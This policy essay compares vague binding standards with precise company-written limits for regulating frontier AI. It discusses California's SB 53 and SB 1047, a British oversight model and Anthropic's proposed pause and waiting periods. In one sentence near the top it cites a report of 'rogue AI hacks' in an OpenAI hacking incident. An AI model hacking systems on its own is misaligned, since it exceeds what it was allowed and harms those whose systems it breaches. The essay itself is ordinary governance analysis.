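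The case for binding principles is that nobody can list every danger in advance. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident quite precisely, and most of the categories in its definition require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident. SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This standard is vague, but it would still make sense after every current test is obsolete.

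The case for precise rules is that they settle in advance what a standard like "unreasonable risk" leaves to a regulator or court. When a diesel generator breaks at a nuclear plant, the shift supervisor can look up the deadline for fixing it. A dispute over whether an AI model poses an unreasonable risk may take months to settle, and the developer will usually have more experts and better evidence than the regulator. The developer can release another model in the meantime.

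A vague but binding limit therefore restrains a company more than a precise one the company can rewrite, but only if an outside body has the knowledge and power to enforce it in time. The Commission now has the power but has not yet shown how quickly it can use it. Where no such body exists, a company's own precise rule may well restrain it more from day to day, because staff and outsiders can see when the company breaks it. But that rule is likely to fail when following it becomes expensive, which is when people most need it.

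The British arrangement would let a developer write its own precise limits, since it knows its systems best, while an outside body judged whether they were adequate. The developer could tighten a limit at once but would need approval to relax one. In an emergency, it could still depart from a limit, for instance to keep a defensive model running when the rules required a full shutdown, as long as it reported the departure within an hour.

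Anthropic has moved towards accepting outside control. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei has since suggested that a new law could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. The waiting period would be a definite limit, but someone would still have to define "significantly more powerful".

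Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei proposes for everyone. The gap is a fair measure of how much one company thinks it can commit to while its competitors are free to carry on, and it is the best argument for having someone else set the length.
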